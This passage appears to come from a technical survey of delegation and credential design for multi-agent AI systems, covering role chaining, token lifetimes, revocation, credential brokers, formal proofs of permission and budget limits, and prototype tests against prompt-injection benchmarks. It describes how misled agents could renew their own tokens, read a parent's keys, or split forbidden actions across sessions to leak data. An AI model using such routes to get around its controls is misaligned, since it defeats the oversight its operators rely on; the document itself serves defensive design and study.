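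In the supplier example, the orchestrator, the research agent and the search worker could each use a different role. The worker's credential would last at least 15 minutes, so if the worker finished in two minutes, the credential would remain valid for at least 13 more.

AWS can also carry the original user's name through the chain. An administrator can require whoever starts the first session to set a "source identity", a string of 2 to 64 characters. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, this value persists through role chaining and nobody can change it during a session, so AWS would refuse the request if the research agent tried to set a different value when taking on its role. The value appears in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, and administrators can write policies that depend on it.

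The source identity is only as reliable as the process that first sets it. AWS does not control the value, so a company has to stop users from entering a colleague's name, for example by requiring the value to match the user's login. Each role in the chain also needs permission to carry the value, or the request for the next role fails. CloudTrail does not capture the source identity when an AWS service acts on behalf of an employee.

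The source identity records only the top of the chain, so it would link the worker's query to the user but not to the research agent. An investigator would have to find the intermediate hops in the log entries for each role request, which would be easier if the company gave each agent its own session name.

Role chaining also has no built-in attenuation. A session gets the permissions of the new role, which can be broader than those of the old one. The administrator decides which roles may take on which others, and a program can narrow a session by attaching another policy. If the administrator lets the search worker's role take on the orchestrator's role, the worker can gain permission to send email by requesting that role.

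### Choosing a lifetime

Ellison and colleagues, whose 1990s SPKI design rejected a numerical depth limit, also considered how long a credential should remain valid. For them, the choice comes down to how long the issuer will let others act on "a statement you know to be false". If the company discovers an attack on the search worker one second after issuing its credential, services may keep accepting that credential until it expires. Ellison and colleagues would base the period on risk management, and in business probably on the expected financial loss.

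If theft is equally likely at any moment in a credential's lifetime *T*, the thief can use the credential for *T*/2 on average. A task of length *D* requires *D*/*T* credentials per agent. The table shows the results for a six-hour task and for the tree of 155 sub-agents created when each agent starts five others over three levels.

| Lifetime | Average use after theft | Credentials per agent | Credentials for 155 agents |
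|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 1 | 155 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 6 | 930 |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 24 | 3,720 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 72 | 11,160 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 360 | 55,800 |

Halving a credential's lifetime halves the average exposure and doubles the number of credentials, as long as the lifetime is shorter than the task. The 11,160 credentials in the fourth row are about one every two seconds, which is a modest load for a server. Generating a new 2,048-bit RSA key for each one on the Globus team's processor would have taken more than four hours of computing time.

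The figure for the 24-hour credential is too favorable if thieves can reach the agent only while it is working. A credential issued at the start of the six-hour task would then have between 18 and 24 hours left when stolen, or 21 hours on average. The figures for very short lifetimes may also be too favorable. An automated attack can copy a folder of supplier files in a few seconds, so the difference between one minute and five may not matter much.

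Different permissions can justify different lifetimes. Ellison and colleagues mention the cryptographer Ron Rivest's argument that the party accepting a credential should decide how recent its information must be, because that party takes the risk, at least in commerce. The search service might then accept a 20-minute-old token while the mail server requires one from the last minute.

For the riskiest actions, SPKI allows a check that is valid for only one decision. The verifier gets a signed answer from the issuer that includes a fresh random number, so nobody can reuse an earlier answer. The mail server could run this check before the orchestrator sends a price list. It would learn of a revocation almost at once, but it could not send anything while the issuer was unreachable.

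### When the attacker can renew

Expiry works well against an attacker who has only a copied credential, but it does much less against one who controls the agent. Suppose an instruction planted on a website has misled the research agent. When the agent's five-minute token expires, its runtime requests another as usual. The key and parent are correct and the task is still open, so the server issues the token. The attack can continue for as long as the server keeps renewing the token.

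Proof of possession doesn't change this, because the misled agent's own runtime signs the requests. The one-hour limit on AWS may not help either, because an administrator can allow a role to assume itself again during a session. An attacker controlling an agent with that permission could start a new one-hour session shortly before each old one ended.

A renewal condition that the agent cannot satisfy by itself limits such an attacker. In the supplier example, the user's 30-minute limit applies to the whole task, so the server can issue each agent at most six consecutive five-minute credentials. The server could also refuse renewal once the parent closes the task or a monitoring system flags the agent. Short lifetimes then become useful again because they determine how soon that refusal takes effect.

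### Cascading revocation

If a company discovers that an attacker has misled the research agent, it should also cut off the search worker, which may be following the attacker's instructions. Cancelling the authority of an agent and every agent below it is called cascading revocation.

The gateway in AgentCap does this by checking every token in the chain for revocation. Once the company revokes the research agent's token, the worker's token also fails, even though nobody has revoked it individually. This works only if every verifier has current revocation information. In an early approach to distributing it, issuers sent out lists of revoked certificates, and each verifier used the latest list it had received. Ellison and colleagues point out that an attacker could keep a revoked certificate usable by blocking delivery of the next list. SPKI therefore gives each list an expiry time, and a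 verifier without a current list must reject any certificate that depends on one.

AIP relies mostly on expiry instead. Prakash recommends lifetimes under an hour. An agent's identity document can also point to a revocation list, but the reference software does not enforce checking it.

How quickly a chain of agents loses access depends on how their credentials' lifetimes are linked. Suppose all three agents in the supplier example have five-minute credentials, each parent issues its child's credential, and the company stops renewing the orchestrator's. If a child's credential may outlast its parent's, the orchestrator can issue one to the research agent just before its own expires, and the research agent can do the same for the worker. The worker could then remain active for almost 15 minutes. If every credential in the chain must be unexpired, as with proxy certificates, all three agents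 lose access within five minutes.

The stricter rule makes renewal more work. When the orchestrator gets a new certificate, the chains below still contain the old one and will fail when it expires. The research agent needs a new certificate signed with the orchestrator's new key, and then the worker needs a new certificate too. In a large tree, each renewal at the top requires renewing every certificate below it.

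Revocation also cannot undo what the worker has already done, such as reading files. It may not even close an open connection, because services that use certificates typically check them when the connection begins. A worker that connected to the file server in the fourth minute could still be reading files in the fortieth, unless the server checks again or limits how long connections last.

### Long tasks and issuer outages

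Tasks often outlast the credentials planned for them. GitLab, which makes software for building and testing programs, lets build jobs upload stored files to AWS through a chained role. GitLab's *Limit UploadARN session duration to 1 hour* records that jobs with a time limit of more than an hour failed to upload because the software requested a session longer than AWS allows. GitLab fixed this by capping requested sessions at one hour.

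Steve's file transfers could run into a similar problem. The transfer service may hold his requests until after working hours, and a certificate he created that morning with the default eight-hour lifetime could expire before the first transfer begins. By then, Steve and his smartcard may be unavailable.

Automatic renewal solves this by keeping a program's credentials valid, and AWS already provides it for programs on its main computing services. But if a program's credentials renew for as long as its machine runs, its authority is effectively permanent. For an agent, it would be safer to tie renewal to the task, so that renewal stops when the task closes or the user's time limit passes.

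Frequent renewal also makes every agent depend on the issuer being available. If agents replace their five-minute credentials at the last moment, some will fail as soon as the authorization server goes down, and all will stop within five minutes. Renewing halfway through the lifetime would let them survive any outage shorter than two and a half minutes, but each agent would then need 144 credentials over six hours instead of 72. Credentials issued by a parent agent avoid the problem within the tree, though the orchestrator still has to get its own authority from outside it.

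If services accepted expired tokens during an outage, an attacker with an old token would have a reason to cause an outage.

### Agents that share a machine

Giving each agent its own credential accomplishes little if the agents can read one another's. The Globus team generated a separate key for each process to keep users' privileges apart, since one machine might be running processes for several users. But it stored the private keys in ordinary files, protected only by the operating system's file permissions. Those permissions separate user accounts, so they generally don't stop one program from reading the keys of another running under the same account.

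Sub-agents often run under the same account as their orchestrator, so if the search worker can run commands, it may be able to open the file containing the orchestrator's key. Developers also commonly put API keys in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system makes available to a program. A newly started program normally gets a copy of its parent's variables unless the parent removes them. The worker could then list the variables with a single command and find a key for sending email, even though its own token allows only searching.

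If all three agents run inside one process, file permissions can't separate them. SPIFFE can't either, because it identifies running programs and there is only one. Separate credentials also have no effect if the agents share an open connection, as Claude Code's sub-agents can.

The more two agents' credentials differ, the more strongly the agents therefore need to be isolated from each other. The search worker could run in its own sandbox, with a clean set of environment variables and no access to the orchestrator's files. Alternatively, a protected component could hold all the keys and sign requests for the agents, as the kernel does in InterSAGE.

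### Credential brokers

A secret is especially exposed if it enters the model's context. An attacker can plant an instruction to repeat the secret, and the runtime may save it in a transcript. A credential broker avoids both risks by keeping the secret outside the agent and adding it to requests after they leave the agent.

InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports that at a conference in November, Amanda Walker, who directs engineering for privacy, safety and security at Google, treated AI agents as an insider-risk problem operating at machine speed. According to Le Fil IA's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), an AI-written summary of the InfoQ report, she warned against giving agents a person's own credentials and recommended that orchestrators create narrower tokens for their sub-agents. She also described proxies that give an agent a temporary dummy key and replace it with the real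 one in outgoing traffic.

For the search worker, such a proxy could work as follows:

1. The broker creates a dummy key for the worker and records that it is good for the search service for five minutes.
2. The worker's runtime puts the dummy key in its request, as it would with a real one.
3. The sandbox sends all outgoing traffic through the broker. The broker checks the dummy key, the destination and the requested action.
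4. If they match its record, the broker substitutes the company's real key and forwards the request.

The broker can make access short-lived even when the outside service offers only a permanent key, because the dummy key expires and the sub-agent never has the real one. It can also give each sub-agent a different dummy key and cancel one without affecting the others. However, the outside service receives the same company key every time, so only the broker's log shows which sub-agent made a request.

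The broker must check the destination before it inserts the real key. Otherwise, a misled worker could send the dummy key to an attacker's website, and the broker would swap in the real one on the way out. Checking the action also matters, because an agent can misuse a key it cannot see. If the orchestrator asks to email the price list to an outside address and the broker checks only that the request is going to the mail service, the broker will supply the key.

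A broker also collects many valuable secrets in one place. The Globus community had a similar service, MyProxy, which could hold users' long-term keys and issue short-lived certificates to anyone who logged in with the right password. Tuecke and colleagues warn that an attacker who breaks into such a repository may get every key in it, and strongly suggest storing the keys in special hardware. The hardware would help prevent copying, but the attacker could still use the keys to sign certificates for as long as the break-in lasted.

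## What has been proved about delegation chains

A narrow credential for the search worker protects the user only if no agent further down the chain can get around its limits. Researchers have proved several guarantees of this kind. The proofs are short, and most failures would come from assumptions that don't hold in practice.

### Attenuation along a chain

Let *P*₀ be the permissions the user grants and *P*ₙ those of the agent *n* hops away. If every hop obeys the attenuation rule, *P*ₙ₊₁ ⊆ *P*ₙ, then every agent's permissions are a subset of the user's grant.

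The proof is by induction. The claim is trivially true for *P*₀. If it is true for the agent at depth *n*, then everything in *P*ₙ₊₁ is also in *P*ₙ, and therefore in *P*₀. The claim then holds at depth *n* + 1, and so at every depth. In the supplier example,

{search} ⊆ {search, read supplier files} ⊆ {search, read supplier files, send email}.

The search worker cannot send email, and neither can any agent it starts. The user also knows in advance that no agent in the chain will have permission to pay an invoice, however long the chain becomes.

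Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, prove the same result for more detailed grants. Their grants list effects, such as disclosing a certain file to a certain person, along with conditions such as an expiry time or a required review. A child's grant may remove effects and add conditions, but not the reverse. The induction works as before. To conclude that no agent can cause an effect outside the user's grant, they also assume that a verifier checks every action using a complete list of the action's possible effects. If a tool has an effect missing from its description, the guarantee fails without anyone noticing.

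Listing permitted effects instead of tools limits what prompt injection can do. Wei and Xiong prove that text an agent reads can influence which permitted effects occur, but cannot add to them. This result supports the earlier suggestion to fix the price-list leak by limiting the orchestrator's email permission to the user's own address.

A grant can also lose restrictions on its way to the service. For example, a mail service may support a "send email" permission but have no way to limit it to one recipient. Wei and Xiong show that a series of verifiers enforces every restriction if each translation between systems preserves the grant's meaning. If a translation drops a restriction, the next verifier allows more than the user intended.

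Patil describes attenuation in SentinelAgent as "enforced by construction", meaning that the central service that signs every token enforces it. The guarantee therefore depends on the service's code being correct. Patil also used a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified model of a system can reach. It checked six of the design's seven properties across 2.7 million states and found no violations. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent, but the checker would not find a bug in the service's code.

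### The Agentic Principal Chain

Attenuation treats each permission separately. An agent that may read confidential files and may send email can combine the two to leak a file, without exceeding either permission. In *Bounded Agents*, Xabier Muruaga proposes the Agentic Principal Chain to prevent such combinations. The infrastructure records the whole session and checks each new action against the earlier ones.

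Each agent has a scope *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*), where

- *R* is the set of resources it may use,
- *A* is the set of action types it may perform,
- *D* is the set of data classifications it may handle, and
- *X* is the set of pairs of action types that may not both occur in the session.

Two scopes combine by the rule

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

A child agent can never have more permissions or fewer prohibitions than its parent. At each hop, the infrastructure combines the parent's scope with a scope for the child's role. Suppose the user's scope allows searching, reading, and sending email outside the company, but forbids combining reading with sending. If a research agent's role covers only searching and reading, it gets those two actions and also inherits the ban on the combination, even though it cannot send email at all.

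The six session limits mentioned earlier form the model's delegation budget. They cover depth, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, blast radius, combinations of actions across domains, and computing cost.

### Blast Radius Monotonicity

"Blast radius" here means the resources an agent could affect if an attacker took it over. Each resource *r* has a score between 0 and 1. By default, 40% of the score's weight goes to how many people and systems the resource affects, 40% to how hard the damage is to reverse, and 20% to how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's examples, a shared team document scores 0.40 and sending an outside email scores 0.78.

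Using a resource consumes part of the agent's blast-radius budget. If *β*ᵢ is agent *i*'s ceiling and *c*ᵢ the amount already consumed, the agent's blast radius is

*BR*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ ∩ {*r* : score(*r*) ≤ *β*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ}.

The theorem is that *BR*ᵢ ⊆ *BR*ᵢ₋₁, so no agent has a larger blast radius than its parent. In the proof, the child's resources at each hop are a subset of the parent's because scopes only narrow. The child's remaining budget is also no larger than the parent's, because its ceiling is no higher and it inherits the parent's consumption as a minimum. Every resource that fits the child's remaining budget therefore fits the parent's too.

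Suppose the orchestrator's ceiling is 1.0 and each hop multiplies it by 0.7, the default in *Bounded Agents*. The research agent's ceiling is then 0.7. It can read a supplier file that scores 0.40, but cannot send outside email, even if someone gave it that permission by mistake.

The proof assumes that

- scopes narrow at every hop,
- ceilings never rise,
- each resource has the same score for every agent in the chain,
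- the infrastructure updates consumption before each action, and
- a child's recorded consumption is never below its parent's.

The last assumption is hard to meet because the parent may keep working after it delegates. If the orchestrator sends one legitimate outside email, it has 0.22 left. A research agent still working with its original 0.7 could then read a file that its parent could not, which would violate the theorem. If the infrastructure updates the research agent's consumption to 0.78, the theorem holds, but the agent is over its ceiling and must stop its research.

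The theorem also allows the blast radius to stay the same at every hop. Whether it shrinks depends on the settings.

### Composition Soundness

The other main theorem in *Bounded Agents* is that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome, provided the list of forbidden pairs is complete. The proof is by contradiction. A sequence that did produce such an outcome would have to contain both actions of some pair on the list. But when the agent requested the later action, the earlier one would already be in the session's history, so the verifier would refuse the request.

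In the supplier example, an orchestrator that has read the price list could not then email anyone outside the company. The same would be true if the research agent had read the list instead, because the history covers the whole session.

The theorem needs four assumptions:

- Each forbidden outcome requires at least one particular pair of action types.
- The list contains at least one such pair for every forbidden outcome.
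- The verifier checks actions one at a time.
- The list doesn't change during the session.

The first assumption excludes harm from a single action, such as deleting a file. In the model, only the scope guards against that harm. The second assumption holds only if people foresee every harmful combination and sort every tool into the right action type. In one benchmark, removing a single pair from the list let 39.9% of data-stealing attacks through.

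Checking actions one at a time matters because sub-agents work in parallel. If the research agent tries to read the price list at the same moment as the orchestrator tries to send an outside email, both checks could run against an empty history, and both requests could be approved. A single queue prevents this, but every agent in the session has to wait its turn.

A list of pairs can also block useful work. If reading a public address list and reading a price list count as the same action type, the orchestrator cannot email a supplier after reading either. Muruaga therefore lets the user's declared intent override a pair if it explicitly authorizes both actions. The overrides are fixed before the session starts, and the theorem then applies to the shorter list. But in the supplier example, the user authorized both reading files and sending email. If that authorization covers outside recipients,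 the override can remove the pair that protects the price list.

An attacker may also avoid a forbidden pair of actions by adding a step, such as copying a confidential file into an ordinary document and then sending that document to a colleague. To prevent this, the model can forbid longer ordered sequences, and intent cannot override these prohibitions. The proof is much the same, since the verifier refuses any action that would complete a forbidden sequence.

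Muruaga proved both theorems by hand, without a computer check. The theorems apply to any system that follows the model's rules, but an error in a system's code could still break the guarantee.

### Why a limit on each path is not a limit on the tree

All the results so far apply to a single chain from the user down to one agent. A tree of agents contains many such chains, and a limit that holds on each chain may not hold for all of them together.

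Permissions cause little trouble here, because ten workers that may each only search may also only search as a group. Spending limits, however, add up across workers. As with the 20 search workers in the AIP example, a research agent with 0.50 dollars can give each of ten workers a valid ceiling of 0.50 dollars, so together they can spend 5.00 dollars. That is the user's entire limit for the supplier report, and the orchestrator could start several such research agents.

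AIP allows this by design. Prakash describes its budgets as "per-token authorization ceilings, not running balances", so even a single worker could make two 10-cent purchases with a 10-cent token unless the runtime tracks total spending.

Other consumable limits have the same weakness. Wei and Xiong point out that two agents permitted to make one purchase each will buy two items. Blast Radius Monotonicity also limits each path separately. If ten research agents, each with a ceiling of 0.7, each read a file that scores 0.40, together they consume 4.0, although the orchestrator's own ceiling is 1.0. The theorem permits this unless the infrastructure keeps one total for the session.

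Branches of a tree may also share data. Patil argues that two chains that are each safe remain safe together if they share nothing, or only read what they share. If both can write to the same records, the central service has to recheck a chain whenever the other changes something it relies on. Five of Patil's 50 test combinations needed this rechecking.

### Lent budgets

A tree-wide limit needs a stronger rule at each hop. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) uses one that counts all of an agent's children together. If *B* is the agent's budget, *c* its own spending and *B*₁, …, *B*ₖ its children's budgets, then

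*c* + *B*₁ + … + *B*ₖ ≤ *B*.

The proof works upward from the bottom of the tree. An agent with no children uses at most its own budget. If each child and its descendants together stay within that child's budget, the parent's branch uses at most *c* + *B*₁ + … + *B*ₖ, which the rule limits to *B*. Repeating this step up to the orchestrator shows that the entire tree stays within the orchestrator's budget. Retries draw on the same budget, so the result still holds. If the plan for the tree is known in advance, software can check the rule before the first model call.

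Under this rule, the research agent could give each of its ten workers at most 5 cents, which would leave nothing for itself. *Agent Contracts* (2026) suggests holding back 10 to 15% for coordination and unexpected costs. With 10% held back, each worker would get 4.5 cents. When a worker finishes, its unspent money returns to a pool for the others.

*L3M*, Amazon's runtime, treats budgets as loans of model calls. A parent cannot lend more than it has left, and a child's loan returns to the parent when the child retires. If the research agent has 50 calls and lends four to each of ten workers, it has 10 left, and the runtime would refuse a request to lend 11 more.

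The runtime's code is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, so its theorems are about checks in the code that runs. The one for budgets states that after a parent makes a batch of loans,

(sum of the children's limits) + (what the parent has left) ≤ (the parent's original limit).

The theorem covers only one batch, so it doesn't rule out a repayment error that credits a parent with calls its child has already used. Covering a whole run would require a proof about later loans, repayments and updates.

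*L3M* proves that an agent's permissions lie within those of the agent at the top of its tree, plus each ancestor's own code branches and mail permissions. The top agent's permissions alone are not a valid limit in this runtime, even after a single hop, because a child may receive access to its parent's own branches, which the parent's stored grant does not list. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent has no more authority than its immediate parent, because a grandparent can later give it more. It also stops applying once a person changes a grant partway through.

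### Shared accounts and their costs

The alternative to dividing the money is to leave it in one account that every agent draws on. *FactGate* (2026) does this for data. It limits how many facts a task may extract from a database, and counts the facts extracted by all the agents in a tree in a single record. If a parent and child request the same fact, it counts once. A child with a lower limit can obtain new facts only while the total for the whole tree is within that limit. However, a person must approve every child's grant, so the prototype does not support agents that delegate on their own.

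| Method | What the ten search workers get | Most the workers can spend | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ceilings | 0.50 dollars each | 5.00 dollars, if each keeps to its ceiling | No limit on the total |
| Lent budgets | 0.05 dollars each | 0.50 dollars | Money sits idle with workers that don't need it |
| Shared account | Access to one account of 0.50 dollars | 0.50 dollars | Every payment depends on the account |

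A shared account must reserve money before an agent spends it. If two agents both see that 10 cents remain and each spends 10 cents, the account is overdrawn. Wei and Xiong prove that shared limits hold if checking the balance and reserving the money happen as one indivisible step, and if the system refuses payments whenever the account is unavailable. An account failure can therefore halt every agent that needs to spend money.

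Lost messages cause a subtler problem, which Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, analyze in detail. Suppose the research agent gives two workers 10 cents each for paid database queries:

1. One worker spends its 10 cents.
2. The other worker sends its payment, but the confirmation gets lost.
3. The system assumes that the payment failed and returns the 10 cents to the research agent.
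4. The research agent gives the money to the first worker, which spends it.
5. The delayed payment goes through.

The workers have now spent 30 cents from a budget of 20, although every allocation looked correct at the time. Waiting longer before the refund does not solve this, because the system cannot distinguish a failed payment from a slow one. Zhu and Wang's method keeps the money reserved until the service confirms the payment or proves that it did not happen and cannot happen later. If neither proof arrives, the money remains unusable.

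It has also been proved that no accounting system can keep shared money available during every network failure without risking overspending. Suppose 10 cents remain and a failure cuts two workers off from each other. Neither can tell whether the other has spent the money, so if the rules let both proceed, they may spend 20 cents. To keep working safely, each worker needs a share that already belongs to it alone. Lent budgets provide this, but moving unused money between workers still requires communication.

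Zhu and Wang's guarantee holds only if each action has a firm upper limit on its cost before it starts. For a model call whose price depends on the length of the answer, the system must reserve the most the call could cost, which leaves less for other agents. The guarantee also requires reliable storage and a gateway that every payment passes through. Zhu and Wang proved the result by hand, checked small cases with a model checker, and tested a two-process prototype by deliberately crashing it.

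Strict accounting may be worth these drawbacks. Zhu and Wang cite a catalog of 63 budget overruns in production systems. For a 50-cent search task, a small overrun may matter less than a delay, and ordinary ceilings with a spending alert could be enough. The case for strict accounting is stronger when an agent buys goods or sends payments.

### What lies outside the proofs

None of these theorems prevents a harmful action that the user's grant permits. Muruaga does not claim to prevent an agent from choosing a bad action within its permitted scope and intent, and Prakash does not claim to prevent agents from colluding within theirs. In the supplier example, the search worker may only search the web, but its search terms could contain confidential details that the research agent put in its instructions, without either agent exceeding its permissions.

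*L3M* describes a way to limit such leaks. If the research agent's message to the worker always has a fixed length of *k* bytes, the worker can reveal at most 8*k* bits about the private files (1,600 bits for a 200-byte message), no matter how many searches it runs. The same idea can limit what a sub-agent sends back to its parent. For example, a sub-agent with no permissions can read a suspicious page and be allowed to answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear", so a planted instruction cannot reach the parent as text. Both limits hold only if the agents cannot communicate in any other way, including through the timing of their messages. The runtime doesn't yet enforce the byte limit, and a one-word answer can still be wrong.

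The proofs also hold only if the verifier is honest and works correctly. Attenuation does not prevent a verifier that skips its checks from accepting an expired token or allowing an email that nobody authorized. Central designs concentrate this risk in one service. Patil shows that an attacker who defeats some of SentinelAgent's seven properties still faces the others, but an attacker who controls the central service can defeat all seven at once.

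Finally, an attacker can spread the steps over several sessions. On Monday, a misled agent reads the price list and saves it in a notes file. On Tuesday, an agent in a new session sends the notes to an outside address. Each session's history contains only half of the forbidden pair, so Composition Soundness holds in both even though the list leaks. Muruaga tried this kind of attack and the model allowed it, as expected from its rules. Budgets have the same gap, since a new task in *FactGate* starts a new account. Closing this gap would require a record that follows the data or the user across sessions. The longer the record lasts, the more harmless combinations it would block, unless someone decides when an old action should stop counting.

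## Prototype tests of security, speed and usefulness

The proofs assume a verifier that works correctly, and several designers have built and tested one. Most of their tests check whether the software follows its own rules. Fewer measure whether those rules stop attacks on a working agent or how many ordinary tasks they block. Very few tests involve more than one agent.

### Speed

Prakash wrote AIP's software in both Python and Rust and timed the two versions on one Apple computer. He repeated each check 100 times.

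| Delegation blocks | Size, Python | Size, Rust | Checking time, Python | Checking time, Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 444 bytes | 520 bytes | 0.110 ms | 0.188 ms |
| 1 | 832 bytes | 940 bytes | 0.178 ms | 0.292 ms |
| 2 | 1,172 bytes | 1,316 bytes | 0.248 ms | 0.403 ms |
| 3 | 1,512 bytes | 1,696 bytes | 0.315 ms | 0.516 ms |
| 4 | 1,856 bytes | 2,072 bytes | 0.379 ms | 0.625 ms |
| 5 | 2,196 bytes | 2,448 bytes | 0.447 ms | 0.745 ms |

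Each extra block adds a roughly constant amount to the token's size and checking time. The search worker's token in the supplier example has two delegation blocks, so a service could check it in under half a millisecond.

Prakash also timed AIP with live models. In each of ten runs, an orchestrator passed a task to a specialist agent, both running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average run took 2.75 seconds, of which AIP accounted for 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086%. Checking alone took 1.46 milliseconds, five to eight times the figure in the table for one delegation block. Timings taken in isolation may therefore understate the delay in a running system, although a user would not notice the difference.

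*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes a broker that combines several ideas from the earlier designs. When an agent wants to delegate, it asks the broker for a new token, which the broker limits to the subtask, ties to the receiving agent's identity and sets to expire soon. Every tool call also passes through the broker. The prototype is about 160 lines of Python. Its checks are the fastest in this section, where all the checks ran on the designers' own machines.

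| Prototype | What the timing covers | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Dantuluri and Sundi's broker | One decision on a tool call | 0.003 ms |
| *Bounded Agents* | All six of its checks on one action | 0.05 ms |
| AgentCap | A three-level delegation chain | 0.15 ms |
| AIP in Rust | A token with five delegation blocks | 0.75 ms |
| SentinelAgent | One delegation, including the intent check | 20 ms |

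The language model in SentinelAgent's intent check takes about 15 of the 20 milliseconds. Even so, 10,000 delegations an hour would need about 1.3 hours of processing a day. Patil estimates 56 hours, which appears to be an arithmetic error.

The figure for *Bounded Agents* comes from a test on an idle laptop. When Muruaga repeated the test with other programs running, the median rose to between 0.08 and 0.09 milliseconds. For HDP, Dalugoda states that a ten-hop token takes under 2 milliseconds to verify and occupies 4 to 8 kilobytes, but does not describe a test for either number. Zou and colleagues have not yet measured InterSAGE. They compare it with AIP only by reasoning through several failure scenarios, such as a stolen operator credential.

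Cryptographic checking takes little time, but these timings leave out most of what would slow down a real deployment. Prakash's agents and tools exchanged messages within one machine, and he has not tested AIP across data centers or under sustained load. A company would also have to replace keys, distribute revocations and fetch the keys of other companies' agents.

Contacting an issuer could take far longer than checking a signature. If each of the three hops in the supplier example required a 50-millisecond token exchange with a server, the exchanges would take 150 milliseconds in total, about 64 times AIP's measured overhead and roughly 5% of a run as long as Prakash's. AIP would avoid most of this delay because its agents can delegate without a server. Prakash has not measured that advantage, and he lists a comparison with a real OAuth system as future work.

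### Whether a verifier follows its rules

AIP's security test consists of six attacks:

- calling an email tool with a token that covers only search,
- delegating a second time when the token allows one delegation,
- presenting a token that expired 60 seconds ago,
- presenting a token signed with the wrong key,
- delegating with an empty context field, and
- changing a character in a token.

Prakash ran each of six attacks 100 times, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. The repetitions add almost no evidence because the checks are deterministic, so a verifier that rejects an expired token once will reject it every time.

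Prakash ran the same attacks against two baselines. The one with unsigned requests stopped none of them, and the one with ordinary signed JWTs stopped four. The JWT baseline missed the extra delegation and the empty context field because it had no rule against either. A developer could add both rules to a JWT system, as some of the 2026 proposals do for depth. The comparison therefore shows that AIP has more rules than a plain JWT, but not that its token format is safer.

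Dantuluri and Sundi's broker resisted 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. Testing with such tokens can reveal careless programming, but nobody would expect random guesses to defeat a sound signature. In another test, an attacker who could present the victim's identity successfully used a stolen token. The researchers expected this because the broker relies on a separate system to establish who is calling.

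In the most striking result, a compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 possible actions under the baseline and an average of 1.5 with the broker, across 2,000 randomly generated scenarios. These numbers follow from the setup, because the baseline gives every sub-agent one credential that covers everything, while the broker permits only the actions in the assigned task. They illustrate the value of narrow permissions but do not show whether an orchestrator would choose them well. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the prototype.

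Patil tested SentinelAgent on 516 scenarios of his own, 150 attacks and 366 legitimate requests. The service checks intent before a delegation, checks each call to an outside program against a list of permitted calls, and afterward checks whether the result is of a permitted type. The full system stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate request.

The two later checks caught all 150 attacks without the intent check. The list of permitted calls caught 130, and the check on results caught the other 20. Before special training, the intent check caught 20 by itself. Patil reports 88.3% for the trained version, but this figure was probably not measured on this benchmark. No whole number of attacks out of 150 gives that percentage, and it matches his result from a separate set of training examples.

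Patil acknowledges the main weakness, which is that he designed both the benchmark and the defense and wrote each type of attack so that one of the checks could catch it. The system also blocked all 45 attacks in a second set, which he describes as an "independent red team". Those attacks use different methods, such as disguised web addresses, but he names no outside testers and says a benchmark built by outside attackers would be stronger evidence. In two small tests with requests written by language models, the service stopped all 15 attacks and allowed all 33 legitimate steps and workflows.

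*Bounded Agents* tests its software on 99 scenarios with delegation chains of two to eight hops, including attempts to widen permissions, exhaust budgets and combine forbidden actions across agents. The software handled all 99 as expected, allowing 23 and refusing 76. Suresh and Gao tried nine times to expand a delegated AgentCap token or reuse it in an unrelated session, and the gateway refused each time.

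Tests like these are worth running because they can expose bugs, and a verifier that fails them should not go into service. They provide much weaker evidence that a verifier would stop real attackers, who would look for actions the designer forgot to forbid.

### Attacks on a single agent

The larger tests in *Bounded Agents* use three public benchmarks of attacks on tool-using agents. They mostly test the design's list of forbidden combinations and its check on task intent. Each benchmark involves a single agent, so the results provide little evidence about delegation.

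InjecAgent has 1,054 cases of injected instructions to steal data or cause direct harm. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has 400 attack tools. For both benchmarks, Muruaga sent the attacker's tool call directly to the verifier, without first requiring a model to follow the injected instructions. He then removed one pair from the list of forbidden pairs and repeated the test. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

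| Benchmark and attack | Cases | No defense | Full list | One pair removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft | 544 | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 510 | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |
| ASB, stealthy | 200 | 100% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| ASB, disruptive | 200 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

All protection against disruptive attacks depended on one entry in the list. Most direct-harm attacks succeeded even with the full list, because they need only one permitted action, such as a payment to the wrong person. The stealthy attacks that got through used two data-export tools that the test had classified as ordinary writing. It is plausible, as Muruaga says, that the existing rules would have blocked these attacks if the tools had been classified correctly.

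The third benchmark, AgentDojo, has a live agent carry out tasks in office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. Muruaga used it for what he calls a compromised-model evaluation. After the agent makes its first legitimate tool call, the test software inserts the benchmark's attack call as if the model had made it. This separates whether an injection compromises the model from what a compromised model can do, which most tests mix together. A defense tested only on a model that resists injections might seem more effective than it is.

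Across 609 pairs of a user task and an attack, the success rate of data theft fell from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four settings. The success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. For attacks that changed something, such as a calendar or a scheduled payment, it fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Some attacks failed even without a defense because they needed information the agent had not yet obtained.

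Eighteen attacks still succeeded. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's task, so the intent check could not distinguish the attack from the task. The other four deleted a file after reading, a combination missing from the list.

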